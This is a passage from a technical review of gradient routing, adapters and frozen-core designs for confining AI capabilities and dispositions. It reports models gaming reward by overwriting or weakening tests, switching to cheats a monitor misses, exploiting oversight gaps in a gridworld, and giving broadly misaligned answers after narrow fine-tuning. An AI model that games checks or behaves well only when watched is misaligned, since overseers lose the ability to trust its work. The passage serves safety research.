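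Under SGTM's strict default setting, the complete model has an 85% compute penalty on biology even before deletion, so a developer could hardly offer it to medical researchers as the full version. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser design that reserves 256 MLP neurons per block instead of 64 and lets biology text update the embeddings and the MLP output matrices. Before deletion, the biology penalty fell to 30%, with a 3% penalty on related subjects and a 1% gain on general knowledge. After deletion, the biology penalty was 88%, compared with 95% for filtering and 99% for the default. The looser model is therefore more useful to trusted users but leaves more biology capability available to everyone else. The 88% figure is based on loss alone, without a relearning test, so the model may retain more of that capability than the figure indicates.

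### When biology takes medicine with it

Some of the cost would remain even with perfect routing, because the confined knowledge overlaps with knowledge the model needs elsewhere. A model that doesn't know how viruses copy themselves inside cells will do poorly on an article about antiviral drugs. Researchers call this overlap "entanglement", and the Wikipedia experiment measured it. The table gives compute penalties relative to the unfiltered model, where negative values are gains.

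| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter (removes biology) | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter (also removes the related subjects) | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The weak filter removed no articles labeled as medicine or chemistry, and the model trained on more of them, yet the model got worse at those subjects. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to do more damage, since it would also remove the biology inside those articles.

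Cloud and colleagues argue that entanglement between capabilities is a reason to use routing. Filtering only weapons-related text out of the training data might leave enough general biology for a model to work out the weapons knowledge itself, while filtering out all biology would make the model useless to biologists. Routing could in principle confine a narrower set of abilities. Cloud and colleagues add that removing a capability may necessarily harm whatever is entangled with it, and claim only that routing plausibly offers a better trade-off between removing that capability and preserving others.

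The SGTM results support that claim when models are compared at the same loss on related subjects. The final models support it less strongly. Compared with the weak filter, SGTM gave up a further 31 percentage points on medicine, chemistry and environment to gain 4 on biology, and it resisted relearning about equally well once general performance was matched. The same-loss comparison uses filtered models stopped partway through training, which nobody would choose to deploy, so it matters mainly to a developer willing to train SGTM for longer. Matching the weak filter on related subjects would take about one and a half times the compute, if SGTM's loss fell at the same rate as an ordinary model's, and the model would learn more biology in the process.

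SGTM looks better than the strict filter on biology and the related subjects, but not on general knowledge. Shilov and colleagues concede that the filters' high biology penalties might make filtering seem practical here, but they argue that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents a filter misses.

GRAM offers a cleaner test because its fields had accurate labels. With those labels, its routing retained and forgot about as much as filtering did. It did better than filtering only when half the labels were missing. This suggests that routing's advantage comes from coping with bad labels, not from disentangling subjects. Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible with any method when subjects overlap heavily.

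### Labels, tuning and engineering

Routing still requires labeled data, and pretraining datasets are so large that developers label them with keyword lists, rules of thumb and small classifiers. SGTM needs the same labels plus a sample of text that is certainly harmless. GRAM's experiments labeled text by the dataset it came from, which takes almost no work for a collection of virology papers but doesn't help with a virology discussion on an ordinary website.

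Tuning can use up some of the compute saved by training in a single run. Cloud and colleagues found ERA sensitive to almost every choice. GRAM has fewer settings, but the values that worked changed between experiments, and an auxiliary factor that suited smaller models was too high at 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues fitted the learning rate and batch size on models of up to 400 million parameters and extrapolated to larger ones. A developer would want a similar rule for the routing settings, because a few failed full-size runs would use as much compute as training the filtered models.

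GRAM also complicates the training code. To freeze a module for part of a batch, the code has to run it on a detached copy of its weights. Roland and colleagues expect a production version to take significant effort and add complexity that leading developers may prefer to avoid. SGTM still needs testing on the mixture-of-experts models that are now common, since Shilov and colleagues used simpler transformers.

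None of the three papers reports using its method in a commercial model, but developers including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic already filter pretraining data, according to Shilov and colleagues.

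## Confining dispositions instead of knowledge

A text about virology can usually be recognized by its vocabulary, but no particular words identify cheating. A Python function that always returns True may be a harmless placeholder in one program and a way to cheat the grader in another. To route a disposition, the developer therefore needs a person, a program or another model to judge and label what the model did. Any such judge will miss some kinds of misconduct more often than others.

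Missed labels do more harm in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, where they don't change the training text. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training data, and the reward determines what it produces more of. If the developer penalizes the cheating that a monitor catches, the model can switch to cheating that the monitor misses.

Cloud and colleagues expect dispositions to be easier to localize than capabilities. A security researcher and a criminal hacker need much the same skills, so these are hard to separate, but the tendency to use them harmfully might still be located in its own part of the network.

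They expect problems to arise after ablation. A developer who removes a capability can freeze the rest of the network and train new layers on top without restoring the missing information. But after removing a disposition, further training might change the agent's disposition again. The network therefore has to work immediately after ablation, even though the remaining parts may now control the agent in situations where they never did during training. This is speculation, and their experiment on dispositions is small.

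### An agent that can see when it is overseen

An agent moves one square at a time on a 5 × 5 grid. Each episode places the agent, a DIAMOND square and a GHOST square at random, and ends when the agent reaches either square or after 32 steps. The developer wants the agent to go to DIAMOND and not to GHOST. Each square is independently under oversight with probability p. If the agent reaches a square under oversight, the training signal shows which square it was. Otherwise, the signal shows only that the agent reached one of the two.

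The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only where someone will check. Cloud and colleagues point out that no reward function can specify the right behavior here, because the agent observes something its supervisor doesn't.

The agent's network has two experts, E_D for DIAMOND and E_G for GHOST, and a gate that outputs a number Γ between 0 and 1 for each state of the grid:

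combined output = Γ · E_D + (1 − Γ) · E_G

A final layer turns this into probabilities for the four moves. REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, makes the moves in an episode more likely if the episode earned more reward than expected, and less likely if it earned less. The reward is 1 for reaching either square and 0 for reaching neither. The oversight labels never change the reward, only which parts of the network learn:

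| How the episode ended | DIAMOND expert | GHOST expert | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At DIAMOND, under oversight | Learns | No change | Moves toward 1 |
| At GHOST, under oversight | No change | Learns | Moves toward 0 |
| At a square without oversight, or at neither | Learns | Learns | Learns normally |

The final layer is trained on every episode. In episodes without oversight, the gate determines each expert's share of the gradient. If Γ is 0.2 in some state, the GHOST expert gets 0.8 of the gradient and the DIAMOND expert gets 0.2. Once the gate has learned from the overseen episodes which expert handles which situation, the episodes without oversight should mostly train the right expert, which is a form of absorption. After training, the developer sets Γ to 1 everywhere, so only the DIAMOND expert acts.

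Cloud and colleagues compared this with two methods that use one expert and no gate. "Naive" training used all episodes, with a reward of −1 for GHOST under oversight and +1 for any other square. Data filtering discarded the episodes with unknown endings. The researchers scored each agent by its true return, which is +1 for DIAMOND and −1 for GHOST, discounted to favor short paths.

At 1% oversight, the routed agent had already learned something useful and did better than both other methods. At 5%, it performed about as well as they did with six times as much oversight. The naive agent learned to avoid GHOST under oversight and, without oversight, to walk to it whenever it was closer. Much of the naive agent's improvement at higher oversight came from the test grids also having more overseen squares. Filtering failed below 40% oversight, however long training lasted, because the agent's choices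 affected which episodes remained in the data.

"Oracle" filtering is a more demanding baseline, though an impossible one in practice, because it observes every ending and then keeps a random fraction of the episodes equal to the oversight level. At 10% oversight, oracle filtering needed three to four times as many training steps to reach the routed agent's performance, but its return per episode ended up about 0.2 higher. The routed agent almost never sought GHOST for its own sake, but it walked over GHOST when that was the shortest way to DIAMOND. Its training had never penalized reaching GHOST, so removing its tendency to seek the square did not make it avoid the square.

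Routing and the gate were both necessary. With the gate fixed at 0.5, the experts specialized early in training and then, on average, lost their specialization. With a gate but no routing, they didn't specialize reliably.

A later reproduction challenged the comparison with naive training. In eight runs per method, the naive agent's true performance rose to a peak and then fell as it learned to exploit the gaps in oversight. The researchers therefore set aside some overseen episodes (half of them in one test) and kept the version of the agent that scored best on those. With this early stopping, the naive agent performed about as well as the routed one across oversight levels, though slightly worse at the 1% level, where its peak was lower. This comparison is rough because the researchers read the other methods' scores off the original paper's graph.

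They also argue that the experiment doesn't model scalable oversight, the problem of helping humans supervise systems on tasks that people can't easily judge. The experiment gives the agent a few reliable labels and many unreliable ones, which is closer to semi-supervised learning.

The critique considerably weakens the claim that routing is the only practical solution in this gridworld. But proponents of early stopping acknowledge that it works only if the episodes set aside resemble the ones that matter. An agent that sees the oversight flag might behave well on the episodes a developer uses to check it. Early stopping also requires that the agent learn to navigate before it learns to exploit the gaps. Two of the original researchers, Cloud and Alexander Turner, later advised Ward and colleagues, who call the gridworld a toy setting and move on to language models.

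### One adapter to keep and one to discard

In gradient routing adapter fine-tuning (GRAFT), Ward and colleagues freeze a trained language model and add two small groups of neurons to every MLP, a retain adapter and a forget adapter. In Qwen3-8B, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer, and together they add about 0.7% to the model's size.

Both adapters are on while the model attempts a task. The monitor then examines each attempt. Flagged attempts keep their full reward but update only the forget adapter. All other attempts update both adapters. The developer also trains the retain adapter by itself on "anchor" tasks, because it will have to work alone after the forget adapter is removed.

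Several details keep the monitor from acting as a hidden penalty or upsetting the retain adapter:

- The forget adapter's update on a flagged attempt is doubled. Otherwise, blocking the retain adapter would halve the total learning from detected cheating and favor undetected cheating.
- Adam, the optimizer, rescales updates by their typical size and would cancel the doubling. The method therefore estimates that size from the gradients as they were before routing.
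- The training algorithm, GRPO, scores an attempt by how far its reward is above the average of its group. GRAFT leaves flagged attempts out of that average.

To see why the last change matters, suppose the model tries a problem four times. One attempt cheats, gets caught and earns 1, one honest attempt earns 1, and two attempts fail and earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the three unflagged attempts score +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. These add up to −0.5, and the retain adapter would mostly learn to move away from what it had just done. Without the flagged attempt, the average is 1/3 and the scores are +2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which add up to zero. (GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, which doesn't change the argument.)

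### Cheating at a number puzzle

The main test is a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model has to combine numbers such as 44, 19 and 35 into a target such as 98. It returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it, and gets the full reward if the solution passes that test. It can therefore cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, removing the check that each number appears exactly once, or swapping in an easier problem. The monitor catches every case of the first cheat and none of the others. Before the experiment, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned the model to cheat sometimes, and it did so on 4.7% of puzzles.

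With no intervention, the model learned to replace the test on most puzzles. With a penalty for flagged attempts, it stopped replacing the test entirely but removed the number check on about 26% of puzzles. The monitor did not flag this, so a developer relying on it would have thought the model never cheated.

The GRAFT model replaced the test on up to 38% of puzzles while both adapters were on. After the forget adapter was removed, it cheated in any way on 1.6% of puzzles, less often than the starting model. It also solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model when cheating was impossible. A model trained by updating both adapters on everything and then deleting one was equally skilled but cheated on about 22% of puzzles, so the routing was responsible for most of the reduction in cheating.

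The other two cheats never became common during GRAFT training, an effect Ward and colleagues call preempting exploration. The model loses nothing by using the cheat that the monitor catches, so training does little to push it toward another. This is useful to a developer, but it left little undetected cheating to absorb.

GRAFT's advantage also depended on the puzzle. When only half of the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both skill and honesty. Inoculation prompting instructs the model to misbehave during training and removes the instruction afterwards, so it needs no monitor during training.

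### Does the discarded adapter hold a disposition?

If the forget adapter holds a general tendency to cheat, it should also make the model cheat in other ways on other tasks. Ward and colleagues tested the puzzle-trained model on programming problems with a similar file layout. With both adapters on, it cheated on 39.6% of them, compared with 11.5% for the starting model and 9.9% without the forget adapter. With both on, it most often cheated by writing the expected answers straight into its code, which the puzzle didn't allow.

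They then tried five prompts that looked less like the training prompts. In one, the model could see the tests but not edit them, and it still hard-coded the expected answers. In the other four, the forget adapter made almost no difference to cheating, and deleting it lowered task performance by 3 to 7 points. The adapter had therefore learned something broader than one trick but still tied to how the training environment looked, and it had also learned some useful skill.

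The six small environments, which used a 135-million-parameter model, also gave less reassuring results when the conditions changed. In one, the model adds numbers and can pad its answers with certain words for extra reward. GRAFT works when the monitor catches only "indeed". When Ward and colleagues had the monitor catch the other words and miss "indeed", the deployed model cheated about 60% of the time. Most of the starting model's cheating involved "indeed", so this monitor missed the most common form. Reversing the monitor in two other environments did little harm, probably because it still caught a substantial share of the cheating.

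Cases the monitor missed at random mattered less. Models trained with GRAFT cheated less than models trained with a reward penalty, even when the monitor flagged only 10% of the cheating it could detect. However, the GRAFT models often did worse at the task.

Leaving the reward unchanged has another weakness. In a harder version of a sorting task, the model came to cheat on every prompt, so the retain adapter had no honest attempts to learn from and learned nothing useful. A penalty did slightly better. Without anchor training, task performance fell almost to zero in two of the six small environments. The anchor tasks in these environments used the same environment with a penalty for flagged attempts, so the monitor slightly influenced the deployed model's reward.

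In the largest experiment, which used a fixed dataset instead of reinforcement learning, Ward and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks, half of which involved cheating. When the models were prompted to cheat on 99 new tasks, the GRAFT model never did, while both the original Qwen3-32B and a model trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30%. Without that prompt, the models from nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, so there was little difference between the methods.

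It's odd for a routed model to cheat less than one that never trained on cheating. One possible reason is that the forget adapter pushed so strongly toward cheating that the retain adapter learned to counteract it on the honest examples, which left an aversion to cheating once the forget adapter was removed. This aversion would be a new disposition acquired during training, and fine-tuning might reverse it. The researchers also note that a model that ignores an instruction to cheat isn't following its user, so developers don't always want this behavior.

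### Steering vectors in place of labels

GRAFT still needs a monitor that catches some cheating. In July 2026, an experiment with Qwen3-4B tested whether a steering vector, which is a direction in the model's internal activations, could replace the monitor. This one was the average difference between the activations for cheating and clean solutions to the same problem, computed from about 20 pairs. If cheating attempts lined up with this direction, the router could send them to the discarded adapter without labels for the attempts themselves.

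The environment came from *Steering RL Training*. It consists of programming problems whose prompt mentions that a function called run_tests() will check the solution. The model can cheat by defining its own run_tests(), which replaces the real tests. The loophole is realistic because a researcher might define the tests before running the model's code, which can then overwrite them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026) pairs this coding environment with a medical one that partly rewards flattery, and compares ways of reducing the cheating, such as penalizing attempts that a monitor detects.

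To save time, the July experiment first used an easier version that added four ready-made cheating solutions to each batch of about 32 attempts for the first 30 steps. The table shows how often the deployed model cheated.

| Direction used for routing | Cheating rate |
|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 0.323 |
| Random direction | 0.094 |
| Cheating versus honest solutions | 0.000 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.000 |

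The vampire direction, which was a placebo, worked perfectly, probably because the cheating solutions came from outside the model while the model had written everything else. The two groups therefore differed in style as well as honesty, so almost any meaningful direction could separate them.

The realistic version used only the model's own attempts. The score was F₀.₅, which combines precision (the share of flagged attempts that really cheat) with recall (the share of cheating that gets flagged) and gives more weight to precision:

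F₀.₅ = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

The score is 0.42 with a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.25, and 0.28 with the two values swapped. The table shows the scores at two places in the network.

| Direction | Residual stream | Weight gradients |
|---|---|---|
| From handwritten pairs | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| From pairs the model wrote | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Vampires versus werewolves | 0.26 | 0.37 |
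| Fitted to the true labels | 0.69 | 0.57 |

None of the directions made without labels scored above 0.5 at any of the four places tested, and the best one here was only slightly better than the placebo. Even a direction fitted to the true labels was mediocre, so part of the problem is probably that no single direction separates cheating from honest work in this model.

The experiment weighted precision heavily because routing an honest attempt to the discarded adapter loses what the model learned from it. The need for high precision was an assumption, based partly on the belief that earlier gradient-routing papers had tested only missed labels. But Shilov and colleagues had varied both missed and false labels in their experiment on removing Spanish, and routing kept most of its advantage. These vectors might therefore work somewhat better as routing labels than their scores suggest, though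 this would need to be tested in a full training run.

A different use of the same direction worked better. The model had two LoRA adapters, one initialized toward cheating and the other toward honest solutions, and was trained without routing. The initialization was meant to make cheating easier to learn in the first adapter. With both adapters on, the model cheated on 52.9% of attempts. Deleting the cheating adapter reduced this to 19.5%, and the model still solved 17.2% of the problems.

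Most of that reduction may not come from the adapter's starting direction. When the experimenter reversed the signs, so that the deployed adapter started out pointing toward cheating, the deployed model cheated 22% of the time and solved 15%. The gap between 19.5% and 22% is small for runs of 30 steps with small test sets. Discarding half of what the model had just learned would explain much of the drop.

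The July write-up contrasts its 63% reduction with near-perfect suppression in earlier work that used labels. The gradient-routing papers it builds on removed knowledge or steered a gridworld agent, but did not test cheating by a language model. The closest comparison that used labels is GRAFT, published that October, which cut cheating on the number puzzle from as much as 38% to 1.6%. The models, tasks and training lengths all differ, so these results can't show exactly how much the labels help.

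Using LoRA may also have hurt the July experiment. Ward and colleagues found that LoRA adapters separated behavior less cleanly than small MLPs did. Two LoRA adapters on the same layer add to the same weight matrix, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ could be any matrices, their gradients would always be equal, so unrouted examples would train both in the same way. Low-rank adapters are more constrained, but the same effect should make them more alike over time. Separate MLPs avoid this because they have their own hidden neurons.

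### Supplying the trait in advance

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains the discarded part before the model learns the task, whereas in GRAFT that part learns to misbehave during task training. The developer trains a LoRA adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, freezes it, and attaches it to the model. A second adapter then learns the task from data that show both wanted and unwanted traits. After training, the developer deletes the first adapter and deploys the model with the second.

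The task data need no labels, but the developer must know which trait to expect and have examples of it. The frozen adapter should reduce the errors that would otherwise teach the second adapter the trait. Consistent with this, the loss at the start of task training was lower with the frozen adapter on.

In one of their nine setups, Riché and colleagues fine-tuned a model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The developer wants the model to answer in French without picking up emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow from fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad advice. The researchers trained the inoculation adapter on 5,000 ordinary chat questions with blatantly misaligned answers, none of them about sports. This adapter reduced the misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, while the model used about as much French.

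The other setups pair traits such as sycophancy, hate speech or a poetic style with wanted ones such as citing academic references or writing in capitals. They cover five model families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Three setups use a trait that a prompt can't easily bring out, which is where inoculation prompting should struggle:

- In the first, the model learns to answer in French encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that it didn't know before. The shift is seven places for the first letter of a word, eight for the second and so on, so "oui" becomes "vcr". The wanted skill is French and the unwanted one is the cipher.
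- The second trains a model on hate speech that it would otherwise refuse to write.
- A third uses a base model, which follows instructions unreliably.

In the cipher setup, the task data contained no unencoded French, yet models trained with inoculation adapters learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher. Prompting did not prevent models from learning the cipher. Because the cipher is a capability, inoculation adapters aren't limited to dispositions.

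Averaged over the nine setups, the plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but retained less of the wanted one than prompting did. Riché and colleagues therefore built two variants with gates that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter. The simpler variant retained about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted trait more. Preventative steering adds a steering vector toward the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. In the second variant, the gates also weaken the task adapter. This variant retained about as much of the wanted trait as ordinary fine-tuning on the mixed data but suppressed the unwanted trait less than the other two versions.

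These averages have wide confidence intervals, and the results varied greatly between setups. Including three setups designed to be hard for prompting lowers its average, although Riché and colleagues counted only the best of three prompts in the four setups about emergent misalignment, which favors prompting.

The control experiments make the mechanism more believable. Attaching a frozen adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on a different trait helped somewhat, but much less than one trained on the target trait. Adapters trained on unrelated examples suppressed the trait about as well as those trained on examples from the same source as the task data, so a developer could in principle reuse one adapter for many tasks.

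### Misbehavior that returns on a trigger

A trait can look absent in ordinary tests and return when a prompt resembles something from training. Inoculation prompting is vulnerable to this because the model may learn to misbehave only when an instruction like the inoculation prompt is present. Riché and colleagues call such triggers surprising backdoors, and checked for them in three setups with 1,920 answers for each prompt they tried. They used system prompts that shouldn't produce bad behavior if read literally, including:

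- a negation of the inoculation prompt, such as "You are not a malicious, evil assistant"
- an innocent sentence that shares its keywords, such as one about good and evil being hard to define
- a sentence with the same structure but unrelated content
- a role from the task's subject, such as a worker in an adventure sports shop.

Models trained with inoculation prompting misbehaved more under all four kinds of prompt. Models trained with the plain inoculation adapter showed no new triggers. Their one small increase in misbehavior, under the keyword prompts, also appeared in the model before fine-tuning. The simpler gated variant had a few weak triggers. The variant with both gates had clear triggers in two of the three setups, though these were weaker than the ones left by inoculation prompting.

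Handwritten prompts reveal only the triggers that someone thought of. Riché and colleagues therefore also had an automated auditor hold 20 ten-turn conversations with each of several models. They collected the 50 user prompts per model that drew the most harmful responses, then tested every model on the pooled set. The models trained with the plain adapter and the simpler gated one misbehaved no more than the original model. The researchers describe this as weak evidence that such triggers are absent or much reduced. They did not audit the variant with both gates, which had the most visible triggers of the three.

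Deleting the adapter removes the most obvious trigger for the trait, since nothing in the deployed model can switch the adapter back on. But when a user asks for the trait directly, models trained this way often show it more strongly than models fine-tuned only on clean data. All nine setups also used fixed datasets, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data. An adapter that makes the model misbehave would be on while the model does this and could fill the data with misconduct, as happened to GRAFT in the harder sorting task.

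## Keeping values fixed while adding skills

GRAFT and inoculation adapters let a model learn a skill and then discard the trait that came with it. A developer could also use localization to protect traits that a model already has. The developer would train a core model until it behaves well, freeze its weights, and then train only a separate module in each specialized copy. A hospital's copy would get a medical module, and a software company's copy would get a coding module. In principle, the developer could check the core's honesty once, then add or remove skills without changing the core.

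Nobody seems to have tested the whole arrangement, in which a frozen core holds the model's values and a separate module learns new skills. The closest design is BAR, which trains new experts beside a frozen one but also changes the shared layers. The arrangement would work only if the core can hold the values, skill training doesn't create new dispositions in the module, and the combined model behaves as the core would.

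### What freezing guarantees

Deleting a LoRA adapter makes each layer compute exactly what it did before, so the developer can undo everything the model learned through the adapter. No unlearning method can guarantee this. The guarantee holds only if nothing else in the model changed, so it fails for GRAM when specialist text updates the core, and for BAR, which averages shared layers from several training runs.

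Freezing also has a long history in continual learning, the study of networks that learn one task after another. Such networks tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2016 Andrei Rusu and colleagues proposed progressive networks, which freeze the trained weights and add a new column of layers for each task. Each new column also receives the old columns' activations as input. PackNet, which Arun Mallya and Svetlana Lazebnik published in 2018, keeps the network the same size. After each task it sets the less important weights to zero, freezes the rest, and trains the zeroed weights on the next task.

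Both methods prevent forgetting because, when the network returns to an old task, it uses only the parts that belong to that task. Honesty isn't a separate task like this, because the hospital's model has to be honest while its medical module is on, when the frozen core never works alone. Roland and colleagues mention both methods as related work, but their problem is different, since all their data is available from the start and they don't train on tasks in sequence.

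### How a module can reverse the core's choice

Suppose a coding agent must choose between reporting that its program fails and claiming that it works. The core gives the honest answer a logit 2 points higher than the dishonest one. With only these two options, the honest answer has probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. Adding a coding module leaves the core's weights unchanged but raises the dishonest answer's logit by 3. The margin becomes 2 − 3 = −1, and the probability of the honest answer falls to 0.27.

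Turning the module down would help, but it would weaken the skill too. If the developer multiplies the module's output by t, the margin is 2 − 3t:

| Module strength t | Margin for honesty | Probability of honesty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.27 |

The honest answer stays ahead only while t is below 2/3. It can also fall behind when modules are combined. If two modules each take 1.5 points off the margin, each would pass when tested alone, with a margin of 0.5, but with both on the margin would be −1. GRAM's modules keep their skills when a developer switches on several at once, but that result concerns predictive loss and doesn't show whether small changes in conduct add up.

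The example treats the module as if it acted directly on the output, but a module in an earlier layer also changes the inputs to later core layers. Freezing those layers fixes the functions they compute, but their outputs can still change, and with them the model's behavior. Suppose a frozen neuron in a late layer outputs max(0, s − 1), where s measures how harmful a request looks, and a higher output makes the model more likely to refuse. When s is 1.5, the neuron outputs 0.5. If a module trained on security research lowers s by 0.6, to 0.9, the neuron outputs 0 and no longer contributes to a refusal, even though its weights are the same.

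### Can the core hold the values?

There is some evidence that developers can locate part of what makes a model behave safely. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments on two safety-trained models and their unaligned counterparts. Copying a trained model's MLP weights into its counterpart transferred at least 2.7 times as much refusal behavior as copying the attention weights. But the effects weren't additive, and copying more of the aligned blocks sometimes reduced refusals. A part that makes one network refuse may have a different effect in another network, including the same core with a new module attached.

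Refusals can also be trained into a small part of a network. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025), training a LoRA adapter only on harmful requests paired with safe answers greatly improved safety, with little effect on general performance. This reverses the frozen-core plan by putting safety in the added module and leaving skills in the original weights. The result suggests that a small adapter can greatly change a model's behavior, which is worrying when the adapter is trained for something other than refusal.

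Both results concern refusals, which are the easiest part of good conduct to recognize. A core that refuses to explain how to make a bomb may still mislead a user about a failed test. It is still unknown whether honesty is as easy to locate as refusal.

### Broad misbehavior from narrow training

The second premise is that a module trained on a skill learns nothing else that matters. The main evidence against this is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task changes a model's behavior on unrelated topics.

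In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw the answer didn't mention. On new programming requests, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers claimed that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50%.

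These rates depend heavily on the questions. The same team's earlier report gave a rate of only 6% on a wider set of 48 questions chosen in advance, as Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*.

The control experiments show which training data caused the change:

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code without explanation | Broad misalignment |
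| The same code, but the user asks for flaws, for example for teaching | Nothing similar |
| Secure code | Nothing similar |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Nothing similar, though the model obeys harmful requests |
| Number sequences from a model told to be evil | Misalignment, strongest when questions copy the training format |
| Number sequences from the same model without that instruction | None or almost none |

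The table partly supports the frozen-core plan, because clean skill data didn't make the models broadly misaligned. But developers can't count on having clean data. Betley and colleagues cite work in which examples of reward hacking caused emergent misalignment, and a module trained to program by reinforcement learning may well learn to hack its reward. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), earlier research found that training on math problems with invalid solutions also made a model more inclined toward evil. A large dataset may contain such problems even if no one includes them deliberately.

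*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites studies in which small amounts of benign training data weakened a model's refusals. This effect is narrower than emergent misalignment.

### Misalignment through an adapter alone

Emergent misalignment can occur without any change to the original weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and Betley and colleagues both report that other researchers produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA adapter, which has only 2,000 parameters for a 1,000 by 1,000 weight matrix. This is the clearest published counterexample to the idea that freezing a model's weights keeps its conduct fixed, because the model with the adapter gave answers that the original would not have given.

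The effect is less uniform than the striking cases suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports misalignment both with one adapter and with adapters throughout the model, but the results were very sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but much of this reversal depended on the length of the answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

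A simple remedy for misalignment caused by training is to finish each module with some harmless training. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found that a few hundred benign samples restored alignment. But *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which later benign training, or mixing in harmless data, only hid the misalignment. It returned when prompts resembled the original training data, which is the kind of prompt a specialized module will see most often.

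### Why the narrow lesson spreads

Researchers still disagree about the cause. According to one account, a language model can represent a careless adviser or a villain because it has read text by and about all kinds of people. Fine-tuning on bad advice makes such a character more prominent, and the character then affects the model's answers on other subjects too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning. Features related to sarcasm, deception and manipulation grew stronger, and features related to the model's identity as an assistant grew weaker. Steering single features made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

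Nadaf tested whether this structure exists before fine-tuning starts, using Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once with a system prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful. Since the answer's words were identical, the difference in activations reflected only who was supposed to be speaking. In each of four fields, Nadaf reduced these differences to four directions out of 5,120. The directions from different fields overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

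Several interventions then tested whether the directions matter:

- Removing them from the model's activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Removing random directions changed nothing.
- Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning at all, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.
- Removing them from the weight updates had no effect (26.6% against 26.7%).
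- Editing them out of the weights after training left the disposition in place.

If this is right, a frozen core contains a reckless persona as well as a careful one, and a module only needs to push the activations toward the reckless one. The third result is especially awkward for localization because it suggests that restricting the direction of weight updates matters less than restricting what the model can represent during training.

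A developer could use the first result and forbid modules from writing along those directions. In the experiment, however, this also removed the narrow behavior the model was meant to learn. That behavior was itself a kind of misconduct, so we can't tell whether a legitimate skill would survive, although Nadaf does report that the interventions that worked reduced the model's capabilities. All the evidence comes from one model. At that size, training on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than training on the same code presented as teaching material, unlike in the original experiments.

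Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model's character changes. They used the model's activations before fine-tuning to measure how close 822 chat prompts were to the fine-tuning data. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts closer to that data drew more evil answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that were only given an evil system prompt showed no such pattern. The correlation is probably inflated, since it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and at the layer where it was strongest, but the pattern appeared across many layers.

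Li and colleagues also rewrote the training data in a different format, for example turning medical advice into code, and misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. The internal direction associated with misalignment was nearly the same for models trained on medical and financial advice (a similarity of 0.77, where 1 is identical) but unrelated for medical advice and insecure code (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. So a developer might need a different safeguard for each module. Nadaf found that code shares its directions with other fields, but measured something different. Nadaf took directions from an untouched model reading about different speakers, while Li and colleagues took theirs from models after fine-tuning.

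Neither account fully explains why training produces a broad change when a narrow one would fit the data. Li and colleagues cite work by Anna Soligo and others, who argue that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misconduct confined to one task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and behaved better elsewhere. This suggests that ordinary training won't reach a narrow solution by chance, though one may still exist.

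The format of the data may offer some protection. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on documents written by people didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, whereas artificial questions and answers made from the same content did. A module that learns a field from papers and textbooks might therefore be safer than one trained on examples of an assistant at work, but most practical skills, such as programming with tools, need training on such examples.

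### What happened to safety in BAR

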